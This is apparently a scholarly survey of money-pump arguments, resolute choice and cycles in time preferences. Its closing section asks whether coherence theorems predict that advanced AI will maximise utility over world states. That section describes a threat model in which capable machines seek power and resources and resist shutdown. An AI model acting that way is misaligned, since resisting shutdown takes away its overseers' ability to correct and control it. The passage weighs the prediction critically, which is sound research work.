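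*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related point against the claim that such people end up badly off by their own standards. If their attitudes to gambles are among their ends, and not just a means of getting good outcomes, how they behave over time may serve those ends well.

Including the past in the outcomes and giving up separability can describe the same behaviour. But someone who includes the toss in the outcome has to say why it matters there, and fairness is a good answer. Giving up separability allows any lost possibility to count, without the person having to say what is good or bad about having lost it.

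The mother's case also shows that a chance someone has already lost may have to count. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, place value in the chances that people have, and suggest that a half chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a chance p were worth √p, for example, two half chances would together be worth about 1.41, while giving one child the treat outright would be worth 1. But if only the children's present chances counted, the mother would want to toss again to restore them to one half each. To stop, she has to give value to the chance that Benjamin had and lost.

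Bradley and Stefánsson note that such preferences can make a person averse to information. If a friend could tell the mother how the coin would land, she might ask the friend not to, because a toss whose result she already knew would no longer give both children a chance.

The academic can't simply use the mother's defence, because the mother would care about fairness even if nobody had ever thought of a money pump. The academic needs a reason to turn down a contract they prefer, and so far has only a wish not to be exploited.

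### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents can rationally be resolute. A resolute agent compares the results of all the plans available at the start, adopts one with an acceptable result, and then carries out each step, including steps they would not have chosen without the plan.

With cyclic preferences, it isn't obvious that any result is acceptable. *Money Pump with Foresight* distinguishes two kinds of cycle. In a benign cycle, the agent can still judge some option worth choosing from the whole set, even though they would prefer another option to it in a pairwise choice. In a vicious cycle, no option is worth choosing, so a resolute agent has nothing to plan for. McClennen avoided the difficulty by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing.

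Suppose the academic's cycle is benign and A, B and C are all acceptable, but A− isn't. In the ordinary money pump, the academic might plan to trade twice and stop at B. At the outset they prefer A− to B, but according to McClennen, adopting the plan changes this preference, so once they hold B they would rather keep it.

There are three plans that avoid paying in the Upfront Money Pump, where the dean first offers to leave the academic alone for $20, then offers B and finally C:

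| Plan | Result | Where the plan goes against a preference between two results |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the deal, then take B | B | at the first offer, since they prefer A− to B |
| Refuse twice, then take C | C | at the second offer, since they prefer B to C |
| Refuse everything | A | at the last offer, since they prefer C to A |

Each plan requires the academic to go against exactly one such preference. The cycle makes this unavoidable, but it matters where it happens. The first plan requires them only to compare B with everything the offers could lead to, instead of with A− alone. They need no resolve later, because they would take B at the second offer anyway. The last plan requires them to remember at the end what they decided at the beginning, and to act on it.

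### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. In the simplest, resolute agents follow their plan even though they prefer not to. The academic would refuse C at the last offer while preferring it, all things considered, to A. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, because the preference already takes in everything the academic cares about. A defender can answer that agents who follow the plan end up with something better than they would have had without it. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but by the last offer the academic could do better still by dropping it.

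His reply is convincing if the only alternatives that matter are those still open, but the two sides disagree about exactly that. A more neutral test is whether the academic can explain the refusal without mentioning the plan, and they can't when only A and C are available.

On McClennen's account, the plan changes the preferences, and Gustafsson again counts it as a success for the money-pump argument if someone escapes the pump by giving up cyclic preferences. But a diner who has hesitated between three restaurants may lose interest in two of them after booking a table at the third, and it doesn't follow that the earlier interest was a mistake. Unlike the diner, however, the academic has to change preferences to avoid a loss.

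Gustafsson also objects that adopting a plan, if it changes one's preferences, is an extra option that belongs in the description of the problem. The dean could then attach a high enough cost to that option to make it unattractive, and the academic would face the original problem again. *Money Pump with Foresight* denies that adopting a plan is an extra option. A resolute agent can abandon the plan at every offer and has to decide each time not to, so the choices are the ones that were there already. Moreover, if the academic can keep A only by an effort they would pay more than $20 to avoid, it is no longer clear that they could have kept it for free. Gustafsson could answer that refusing three offers is free and that only the academic's own preferences make it an effort.

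On another account, an agent who adopts a plan becomes unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people who stick to their plans could usually have done otherwise. Where it is true, as for Odysseus tied to the mast, tying oneself up is again a separate option.

Some defenders appeal to a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson thinks the preference need not be second-order, because a preference about how one chooses can count among the agent's other preferences. The outcomes at the last offer then become "A, having stuck to the plan" and "C, having broken it". This applies the mother's defence to plans, and it raises the same question of whether the difference is worth caring about.

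Gustafsson thinks that merely having decided to do something isn't a reason to do it. The academic had reasons for adopting the plan, but those reasons have lapsed by the last offer. Wanting to avoid being money-pumped isn't a reason to stick to the plan either, because by the third offer of the ordinary pump, the academic can no longer get A for free, whether or not they pay. Refusing A− to avoid being pumped would be like sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

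Nothing is sunk yet when the dean asks for $20 in the Upfront Money Pump, so the objection needs an extra step. Gustafsson points out that once the academic has refused the deal, nobody can pump them any more, so a dislike of being pumped would not affect the later offers, and they would take B. Since they can foresee this, they know at the start that they won't end up with A, and should treat its loss as sunk in any case.

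This holds for someone whose only objection is to being pumped. Someone who values keeping their resolutions, as many people do, would still have a reason to refuse B and C. A person who has quit smoking, for example, may refuse a cigarette partly because they said they would, and would think less of themselves if they gave in. Gustafsson would have to say that this person is irrational, or that they really care about their health or their confidence in future resolutions. The second answer is plausible for smoking but harder to apply to the academic, who will never see the dean again and has no health at stake. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may care about in this way departs from a purely formal decision theory. His case against resolute choice therefore rests on the same kind of judgement as his case against describing outcomes too finely.

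The sixth account is less demanding, since agents follow their plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help the academic, who prefers C to A at the last offer, but it helps people with gaps in their preferences. Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange. They have an apple, refuse to swap it for an orange, and are then offered a bruised orange. If they can't compare the apple with the bruised orange either, their preferences give them no reason to refuse, and they may end up with a bruised orange when they could have had a sound one. If they stick to a plan of keeping the apple, they avoid this without acting against a preference.

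Gustafsson replies that it is hard to see what would be irrational about taking the bruised orange at that point, since the person doesn't prefer the apple. That shows at most that the rule isn't compulsory. Someone who follows it still avoids the loss without acting against their own preferences, so letting past choices affect present ones is much easier to defend for people with gaps in their preferences than for people with cyclic preferences.

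### Safety without consistency

If the past may count, a trader can avoid exploitation with much less consistency than the axioms require. A trader might accept every swap they prefer, except one that would return them to something they have already given up. Starting with A, they would swap it for C, then swap C for B, and then refuse A−, which is A less a payment. On another day, starting with B, they would pay for A. No ranking of A−, B and C describes these choices, yet the trader never pays to get back something they gave up.

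Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On Money Pumps*, study the question in general and formally define invulnerability to money pumps. Someone who never traded would be invulnerable, so Cubitt and Sugden add a second requirement, maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions besides maximal opportunism to recover a choice function that fits an ordering and obeys the sure-thing principle.

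Cubitt and Sugden's result is consistent with the proof for the Upfront Money Pump. They ask what follows if an agent's behaviour is safe from exploitation, whereas Gustafsson starts from cyclic preferences and assumes that the agent acts on them at each point without regard to the past. Their result does mean that an argument from "this agent can't be exploited" to "this agent has a utility function" needs a further premise, and Gustafsson uses separability.

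### A recent use of the principle

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) uses a similar premise to argue against preferring bets with known chances. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing a red ball from an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls, and would also rather bet on tails than on black.

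Someone who prefers betting on heads to betting on red, and betting on tails to betting on black, will learn before the bets pay out whether the coin and the ball match (heads with red, or tails with black). If the coin and ball match, heads and red win or lose together, so those bets are equally good, and so are tails and black. If they don't match, heads is as good a bet as black, and tails is as good as red. Anyone who still preferred heads to red would then have to prefer black to tails, the reverse of their earlier preference. Whatever they learn, at least one of their two original preferences therefore disappears or reverses.

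Say it is the preference for heads over red. A dealer can use it as follows:

1. The person holds a ticket that pays on heads and carries a small fee. The dealer offers to end the dealings if they accept a slightly larger fee.
2. If they refuse, they will learn whether the coin and the ball match.
3. The dealer will then offer to swap their ticket for one that pays on red and carries no fee.

Whatever they learn, they will no longer prefer the heads ticket, so they will swap it for the red one to save the fee. But at the start they prefer the heads ticket to the red one, even with the larger fee. They foresee the swap, so they accept the larger fee, although they could have kept their ticket for the smaller fee by refusing twice.

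Like the Upfront Money Pump, this argument doesn't require people to trust themselves after making a mistake. But Elga and Gustafsson do assume that once someone has learned a fact, only what the bets pay in the remaining possibilities matters. In their example, a lottery on the numbers 1 to 500, someone who learns that the winning number is 5 or 18 shouldn't care what either of two tickets would have paid if 6 had won. That is very plausible for tickets, though Machina would ask whether a lost possibility might still matter in other cases. The argument also assumes that people predict their later choices rather than settle them in advance. Someone who could resolve at the start to keep the heads ticket would not pay the larger fee. Elga and Gustafsson leave that reply to the existing debate about resolute choice.

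### One moment at a time

Brian Hedden defends the view that rationality concerns only one moment at a time. What a person ought to do now depends on what they believe and want now, and their attitudes at other times have no more authority over them than other people's attitudes do. On this view, an old plan isn't binding, but like a friend's advice, it may be evidence that something was worth doing.

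*Money Pump with Foresight* reaches a similar view through the example of a married couple who jointly own a velvet sofa that either may trade. The wife likes leather best, then velvet, then linen, and the husband prefers linen to leather. The wife pays a dealer to swap the velvet sofa for a leather one, the husband pays to swap leather for linen, and the wife pays to swap linen for velvet. They have their old sofa back and have paid three fees, though neither has cyclic preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. The couple would do better to coordinate, but neither is irrational if they don't. The paper treats a person's successive decisions in the same way.

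In a second case, someone fears that tomorrow they will be brainwashed into doubting a claim H. They think there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow they will give H a probability of exactly ½, and that if this happens, the true probability will be ¾. A bookmaker sells them two bets today, each fair by their current probabilities. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if their probability for H becomes ½. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if their probability doesn't become ½. If it does, the bookmaker will buy the second bet back tomorrow for 10, which the person will then consider fair. They lose 1 overall whether or not their probability becomes ½, because if it doesn't, they lose 1 on the first bet, and if it does, they gain 4 on the first and lose 5 on the second.

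Even someone who foresees all this takes the bets if each carries a small bonus and the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless. It isn't irrational to distrust one's brainwashed self, so a sure loss over time doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the person's present attitudes. The paper concedes that the comparison with cyclic preferences is imperfect, because the academic expects no brainwashing and will want the same things tomorrow as today.

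On this view, resolve is an ability that varies between people and can be trained. *Money Pump with Foresight* recommends considering only the plans one expects to carry out. An academic who knows they keep their resolutions can refuse the dean's deal, while one who knows they don't should pay. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, agrees that someone with cyclic preferences would be safe if they were capable of resolute choice, and regards the lack of that capacity as a misfortune, not a fault.

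Hedden's view supports separability, since it gives past plans as such no role, and so supports the money-pump argument's prediction that the academic will pay. But it also removes one reason for thinking that paying reveals a fault, because the loss arises only from several choices taken together. Gustafsson can repeat that he is criticising the three preferences, which the academic holds all at once. A defender of Hedden's view could accept this and still want an argument against those preferences that doesn't rely on a series of trades. Gustafsson's single-choice version, proposed in 2013, was meant to provide one. It leaves resolute agents no plan to stick to, though Levy argues that parallel objections apply to it.

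If no requirements of rationality link one time with another, it is puzzling that some sequences of choices look so foolish. Ryan Doody suggests that people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves. On his account, a sequence strikes us as irrational when someone could have hidden something unflattering but did not. The academic who stops at the associate professorship can say that it was what they wanted all along, but if they pay to return to the full professorship, they make it obvious that the earlier trades were pointless.

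## Cycles among rewards received at different dates

If rationality concerns only one moment at a time, as Hedden thinks, nobody is irrational merely because they will want something different next year. But the preferences a person has today among future rewards might still form a cycle. Specifying when each reward is received removes some apparent cycles, but not all.

### Changing one's mind as a reward gets closer

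According to Ok and Masatlioglu's *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (2003), most people seem to prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year. If they are just as eager for immediate money a year from now, they will then want the $100 instead. Economists call this time inconsistency, and a classic source is Robert Strotz's 1955 paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Ok and Masatlioglu say the idea of treating a person at different dates as different players in a game, each of whom has to anticipate what the later ones will do, goes back to Strotz.

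A reversal of this kind needn't violate transitivity at any moment. Suppose someone counts money they receive today at its full value and all later money at 80%. Today, the four rewards are worth:

- 100 for $100 now
- 88 for $110 tomorrow
- 80 for $100 in a year
- 88 for $110 in a year and a day

Each reward has a single value, so today's ranking is transitive. In a year, the $100 will be worth 100 and the $110 will still be worth 88. Their ranking will have changed, but it will still be transitive. These values come from a simple version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a popular model that gives extra weight to the present.

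The reversal can still cost this person money. If they hold a voucher that pays $100 in a year, they would pay $5 today to swap it for one that pays $110 a day later. In a year, they would pay another $5 to swap back. But someone who foresaw the second swap would refuse the first.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three conditions that are easy to confuse. They connect the answers to three questions:

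| Question | When someone asks it | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | today | $100 today or $110 in a week |
| Q2 | today | $100 in four weeks or $110 in five |
| Q3 | in four weeks | $100 at once or $110 a week later |

**Stationarity**, which Koopmans applied to whole sequences, here means that moving both rewards by the same amount of time doesn't change the preference, so Q1 and Q2 have the same answer. **Time invariance** means that moving both rewards and the moment of asking by the same amount doesn't change the preference, so Q1 and Q3 have the same answer. **Time consistency** means that the preference between two dated rewards doesn't depend on when one asks, so Q2 and Q3 have the same answer.

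Any two of these conditions imply the third. For example, if Q1 has the same answer as both Q2 and Q3, then Q2 and Q3 have the same answer. Halevy's proof applies this reasoning to all dates and amounts.

The result matters because many studies ask only Q1 and Q2. Unless people's preferences are time invariant, different answers to these two questions don't show that they will abandon their plans. Halevy therefore asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia all three questions. For each question, the students said whether they would wait a week for various amounts between $99 and $110 instead of taking $100. They answered Q3 four weeks after the other two questions in the first experiment, and five weeks after in the second. In the first experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's early or late answers would count for payment. In the second, only the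 late answers counted, and the students didn't know in advance what the later session would involve.

| Conditions that a student's answers satisfied | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 41 | 22 |
| stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| none | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the first experiment, 56 of the 117 students were time consistent. Of the 61 who weren't, 25 had stationary preferences, so Q1 and Q2 alone would not have revealed their inconsistency. Those two questions would also have made 15 of the time-consistent students look inconsistent.

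Halevy suggests ordinary reasons for some of these patterns. A student who doesn't yet trust the experimenter may insist on money today but be willing to wait between the fourth and fifth weeks, provided the money is available in the fourth. That student violates stationarity but is time consistent. Another student may be short of cash on one of the two days. In the first experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one session, and only 4 of them gave time-invariant answers.

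Failures of stationarity can be sensible. Schwarz finds some appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. The coffee drinker who wants three lumps of sugar for Monday's long meeting but one for Tuesday violates stationarity. If the drinker has the same preferences on Sunday and Monday, those preferences are time consistent, so by Halevy's result they can't also be time invariant. On Sunday the drinker wants three lumps for the next day, but on Monday only one.

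The same distinction applies to groups. Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that a group's preferences can't be stationary unless one member dictates them, but can be time consistent if they aren't required to be time invariant.

Halevy assumed that each student's preferences were complete and transitive on any day. He also compared only two dates at a time, so his experiment couldn't have revealed a cycle among rewards at three dates.

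### Two descriptions of one reward

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that time inconsistency can make it rational to have conflicting preferences at a single moment. On his view, people have preferences among outcomes as they describe, or "frame", them. Someone may prefer X to Y under one pair of descriptions and Y to X under another, while knowing that both pairs describe the same two outcomes. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical.

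In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn (2024) discusses Bermúdez's account of a choice between $10 today and $11 tomorrow. The $10 is exciting in a way that the $11 isn't. To counter that excitement, people can think of waiting as resisting temptation and of taking the $10 as giving in to it. They may then prefer resisting to giving in, but still prefer the exciting reward to the dull one. Bermúdez holds that this combination can be rational because it does justice to a complicated situation, as long as the descriptions don't contradict each other or rest on false beliefs.

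Dohrn agrees that describing the options differently can be a good way to resist temptation, but he thinks it works by replacing the preference for $10 with a preference for waiting. A person can do this without ever having both preferences, and a rational person would drop the old one. Someone who kept both couldn't use them to decide, because whichever option they took, they would prefer the other under some description. Bermúdez himself rejects ordinary cycles for this reason. Dohrn concedes only that quasi-cyclical preferences might result from a reasonable way of thinking about the options, which isn't enough to make them rational guides to action.

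Bermúdez replies to critics that some reasons lose their force outside their own frame, so people can't always combine them into one overall preference. That may be true, but it doesn't show that someone in this position has two conflicting preferences. They might have conflicting desires and no preference yet.

It is also unclear whether quasi-cyclical preferences bear on transitivity. If the description is part of the outcome, the person has two preferences among four different outcomes, and these don't form a cycle. If it isn't, they strictly prefer each of two outcomes to the other, which is impossible by the definition of strict preference. Dohrn also assumes that hyperbolic discounting, in which people are less patient about delays that start soon, is irrational. This assumption needs a separate argument, since someone who discounts this way may have a transitive ranking every day.

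### A cycle held on a single day

A person can have a genuine cycle among dated rewards without changing their mind or describing anything twice. Suppose they compare two rewards by discounting the later one, and the discount depends on the gap between them. They multiply the later reward by 0.8 if the gap is one year and by 0.7 if it is two:

| Choice | Discounted value of the later reward | Preference |
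|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $120 in one year | 0.8 × 120 = 96 | $100 now |
| $120 in one year or $145 in two years | 0.8 × 145 = 116 | $120 in one year |
| $145 in two years or $100 now | 0.7 × 145 = 101.5 | $145 in two years |

The person has all three preferences today, and each outcome includes its date. So outcomes with different dates can form a cycle, as can outcomes with the same date, like the shirts for next Monday.

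A dealer could exploit this cycle in a single morning with the Upfront Money Pump. The person holds a voucher for $100 today. The dealer offers first to leave them alone for $3, then to swap the voucher for one worth $120 in a year, and finally to swap it for one worth $145 in two years. Like the academic, the person foresees that they would take the second offer, so their first choice is between $97 now and $120 in a year, which they value at 96. If they care only about the rewards and not about the trades, they pay the $3.

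The person can still make a definite choice if they plan ahead. Suppose they can take $100 now, wait a year for $120, or wait two years for $145, and can't commit themselves in advance. If they discount in the same way next year, they will take the $120 then instead of waiting for the $145. So today they compare $100 now with $120 in a year and take the $100, even though they prefer $145 in two years to $100 now.

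Ok and Masatlioglu prove that planning of this kind always leads to a choice in a large class of problems, even when preferences are intransitive. At each date, the person only has to compare stopping now with the one result they expect from waiting. In a standard bargaining game between two people with the same time preferences, the agreement depends only on how they discount a one-period delay from the present, so it isn't affected by how they compare more distant dates, including any cycle among them.

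### Relative discounting

The usual models of discounting give each dated reward a score, which is its utility multiplied by a factor for its date. A ranking by scores is always transitive. Ok and Masatlioglu (2007), in *A Theory of (Relative) Discounting*, replace the factor for a date with a factor for a pair of dates. In their model, a person weakly prefers reward x at time t to reward y at time s if and only if

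u(x) ≥ η(s, t) × u(y).

Here u(x) is the utility of the reward x, ignoring its date, and η(s, t) is the weight of a reward at time s when the person compares it with one at time t. Swapping the dates gives the reciprocal, so η(t, s) = 1/η(s, t). In the example, η(1, 0) and η(2, 1) are 0.8, η(2, 0) is 0.7, and u(x) is the number of dollars.

These preferences are transitive if and only if, for any three dates r, s and t,

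η(r, t) = η(r, s) × η(s, t).

If the equation holds, one can score every reward by comparing it with a reward today, and the scores rank all other pairs correctly. If it fails, preferences among some rewards violate transitivity. In the example, the product of the two one-year factors is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the factor for two years is 0.7. The person is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in one year, and between $125 in one year and $156.25 in two. But they value $156.25 in two years at about $109 now, so they strictly prefer it to $100 now.

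Discounting is called subadditive when, as here, people discount a long delay less than they would if they discounted each part of it in turn. If preferences are both transitive and stationary, the discount factor for two years must be the square of the factor for one, the factor for three years its cube, and so on. This is exponential discounting, the standard model in economics.

Ok and Masatlioglu allow cycles in their model only when at least three dates are involved. For example, nobody in the model can prefer $100 now to $130 in a year, $130 in a year to $120 in a year, and $120 in a year to $100 now. They regard such preferences as irrational because the passage of time can't explain a cycle that involves only two dates.

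Because the model allows those cycles, it has no utility function over dated rewards. Its function u ranks only rewards without dates. The model covers only single rewards, not sequences of rewards or lotteries, so it doesn't determine how someone with such a cycle should rank whole histories. It also requires that people discount large and small rewards in the same way, but in experiments they often discount small ones more heavily.

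### What the experiments can show

People who answer three questions inconsistently may have made a mistake. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time, independently for each pair. Their answers form a cycle if they get only the choice between a and c wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, or if they get only that choice right, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So about 9 in 100 such people would appear to have cyclic preferences. About nine in ten of those cycles would run in the same direction, so random mistakes could easily look like a systematic pattern.

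Asking the same question many times doesn't solve the problem if people's rankings vary. Suppose someone is equally likely to have any of three rankings when asked: a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b. Then they choose a over b two-thirds of the time, b over c two-thirds of the time, and c over a two-thirds of the time. Their most frequent choices form a cycle, although their preferences are transitive at every moment. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that many supposed demonstrations of intransitive preferences don't rule out this explanation. The same cycle appears if researchers pool the answers of three equal-sized groups, each with one of these rankings.

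A test can distinguish the two cases by adding the percentages of choices that agree with each of the three preferences in the cycle. Any ranking without ties agrees with at most two of them, so the total can't exceed 200 if every choice comes from some ranking. Someone with a real cycle who makes mistakes 10% of the time would choose in line with each preference 90% of the time, for a total of 270.

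Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, tested whether intransitive choices come from random variation in exponential discounting or from comparing rewards one feature at a time. The pattern of intransitive answers in their experiment didn't fit any process that evaluates each reward separately. They thought the best explanation was a rule like one Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, in which people choose by amount when the amounts differ by more than a threshold, and otherwise by delay. The transitive answers seemed to come from a preference for whichever reward arrives earlier or from a constant discount rate.

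A rule of this kind can produce the cycle in the example without discounting. Suppose someone takes the larger reward if it is at least $30 larger, and the earlier one otherwise. They prefer $100 now to $120 in one year, and $120 in one year to $145 in two, because the differences are $20 and $25. But they prefer $145 in two years to $100 now, because the difference is $45.

Daniel Read's *Is time-discounting hyperbolic or subadditive?* (2001) offers a different explanation. Nishimura's *The transitive core* (2018) reports that subadditive discounting fitted a large share of the people in Read's experiment better than any model with one factor for each date. Subadditive discounting can look like growing patience. In the example, the factor is 0.8 for a one-year delay from today and 0.7 for a two-year delay, or about 0.84 a year. This suggests that the person is more patient about the second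 year than about the first. But when asked about the second year on its own, the person applies the same factor of 0.8. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to ask about the later year separately.

Scholten and Read, in *Discounting by Intervals*, report that people tend to have higher discount rates when two rewards are closer together in time. They propose a model in which the rate depends on both the interval between the rewards and how far the rewards are from the present.

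Later studies give less support to the claim that people's preferences actually cycle. An analysis of repeated choices by the same individuals rarely found even the clearest kind of intransitivity, in which a person's most frequent choices form a cycle. Scholten (2017), replying to that analysis in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, acknowledges that in earlier applications of a model he favours, people made each choice only once and researchers often pooled their answers. *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, which accounts for both errors and varying preferences, also finds no systematic violations of transitivity in choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one.

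These results make it doubtful that cycles are common, but they don't exclude subadditive discounting. The person in the example has a cycle only if the two-year reward is between about $143 and $150. Below $143 they prefer $100 now to the two-year reward, and above $150 they prefer the two-year reward to $120 in one year. A study that used a two-year reward outside this range would find their choices transitive. To test for cycles properly, researchers would have to estimate each person's discount factors first and then choose amounts in the range where a cycle should appear.

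### Whether the gap between two dates is a reason

Ok and Masatlioglu see nothing very odd about some cycles of this kind. In their example, someone prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. This person will wait one more week for an extra $50 but won't wait two weeks for an extra $150. The cycle goes in the opposite direction from subadditive discounting, since the person minds one long delay more than the two shorter delays that make it up, taken separately.

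The explanation doesn't justify the combination of choices, though it sounds reasonable for each one. Someone who takes the $250 waits two weeks from today, whichever reward they turned down. If a two-week wait is especially unpleasant, that counts equally against the $250 whether the alternative is $200 next week or $100 today. Like the alternative that Maurice turns down when he stays at home, the gap between two rewards is part of the comparison, not part of what the person lives through.

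The usual reasons for impatience don't justify a cycle either. A later payment may be less likely to arrive, or the person may need cash now. But neither the chance that a payment will arrive in two years nor the person's need for cash then depends on what else was on offer. Such reasons can explain why different dates have different weights, and even why stationarity fails, but they still give each dated reward a single value. To defend a cycle, the person would need a reason to care about the rejected reward itself. For example, they might mind watching next year's payment go by while they wait for a later one. They would then have to explain why that matters, as Maurice does when he appeals to cowardice.

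Without such a reason, these cycles are probably a by-product of comparing options by similarity, as the self-torturer's preferences may be. Ignoring a small difference saves effort and does little harm in a single choice. But a rule of ignoring differences of $20 and $25 while counting one of $45 doesn't determine a choice when all three rewards are available.

Nishimura treats such cycles as mistakes and asks which of a person's true preferences one can still infer from their choices. Under his rule, a choice of X over Y counts as a true preference only if no third option conflicts with it. In the relative discounting model, X must therefore have the higher value whichever date one uses for comparison. Compared with rewards today, $145 in two years is worth 101.5 and $100 now is worth 100. Compared with rewards next year, the $145 is worth 116 and the $100 is worth 100/0.8 = 125. Which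 reward is worth more depends on the date, so the rule doesn't rank them. It also leaves the other two pairs in the cycle unranked.

If today, next year and the year after are the only possible dates, the rule ranks $160 in two years above $100 now, and $100 now above $140 in two years. It doesn't rank $100 now against amounts between about $143 and $156 in two years. Nishimura assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking that their mistakes conceal, so his result can't show that they have one. Someone who doubts this assumption could treat the unranked range as a real gap in the person's preferences, which would then be transitive but incomplete.

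## What artificial agents' preferences range over

The utility theorems are used to judge how people should choose, and AI researchers have also used them to predict how future machines will behave. The boldest prediction is that a sufficiently capable machine will act as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function over future states of the world. Such a machine would probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down, because having power and resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal about the future.

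The prediction that capable machines will maximise utility rules out some behaviour only because the utility function is over states. Shah's construction fits a utility function on histories to any behaviour, so predicting that a machine will maximise utility over histories rules out no behaviour. Defending the prediction about states requires one reason to think that capable machines will satisfy the axioms and another to think that they will rank something like states.

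### Whether a theorem supports the prediction

The usual argument that advanced machines will act like expected utility maximisers starts from "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that unless some utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent will follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off than an available alternative. The argument then adds that advanced machines won't follow such strategies. Yudkowsky applies this argument only to machines shaped by strong optimisation. He has put the probability that a machine powerful enough to matter will have been shaped this way at 75%.

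The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that there are no coherence theorems in this sense. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems connect axioms with utility functions and don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems involve sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

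That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on contestable premises such as decision-tree separability. Philosophers use them to argue that certain preferences are irrational. That isn't enough to predict that advanced machines won't have those preferences, because a machine might avoid exploitation in a way that Gustafsson would call irrational.

Thornley describes one such way for agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent's rule is never to choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. If it has turned down a sound orange, for example, it won't take a bruised one. Thornley argues that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference, provided it knows what offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, and has turned down A, so the rule makes it take C instead of B. By transitivity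 it also prefers A to C. Both remaining options are then worse than A, and an agent who foresaw this wouldn't have turned A down.

The rule doesn't help the academic in the Upfront Money Pump in the same way. After refusing the $20 deal and then B, the academic would have to refuse C, because they prefer B to C. But they also prefer C to A, so the rule would make them act against a preference. Thornley's argument therefore threatens the case for completeness much more than the case against strict cycles.

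Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never loses money overall on a series of moves that returns it to its starting world. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise, those three moves would be a money pump.

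Thornley accepts this theorem but points out that it excludes only cycles and falls well short of proving that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah acknowledges that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move, and that the prices can't change over time. The agent must also be able to return to world 1, so the theorem suits states better than histories. Shah agrees that completeness is open to doubt, but his main complaint is that plain English summaries of theorems usually leave out some assumptions. He thinks AI researchers should argue directly that a machine will have goals.

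*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* quotes a reply in which Yudkowsky asks for an example of what an agent does in a couple of situations that makes it "incoherent yet not dominated". One candidate is an agent that keeps whichever fruit it has. If it has an apple, it refuses to trade it for an orange and a cent, and if it has an orange, it refuses to trade it for an apple and a cent. No utility function over fruit and money that values an extra cent fits both refusals, because the apple would have to be worth at least as much as the orange and a cent, and the orange at least as much as the apple and a cent. Yet if the agent can't compare the two fruits, neither refusal leaves it with something plainly worse. A utility function over histories does fit both refusals, since the agent might simply dislike swapping. Whether the example meets Yudkowsky's challenge therefore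 depends on whether the outcomes are combinations of fruit and money or histories.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace thinks that coherence arguments can matter without proving anything about every possible machine. Even if no behaviour is strictly impossible for a coherent agent, incoherent agents may tend to change, and some kinds of behaviour may become more likely as a result. She describes three ways in which this could happen:

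- An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them.
- Designers, or a training process that rewards success, may make the agent more coherent.
- Coherent agents may do better than incoherent ones in competition.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change its policy, even though some utility function fits its purchases.

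Grace also expects most changes to be modest. An agent that is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is much less likely to come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. She thinks pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directedness, because an agent whose actions undermine each other less will pursue its goals more effectively.

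However, as Grace acknowledges, it isn't clear why an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. Suppose it values an apple at both $1 and $2. It can buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1, and regard both trades as fair, even though it ends up a dollar poorer. It will see the missing dollar as a reason to reform only if it gives more weight to its overall change in money than to its judgment of each trade. A designer who wants the money has a clearer reason to intervene.

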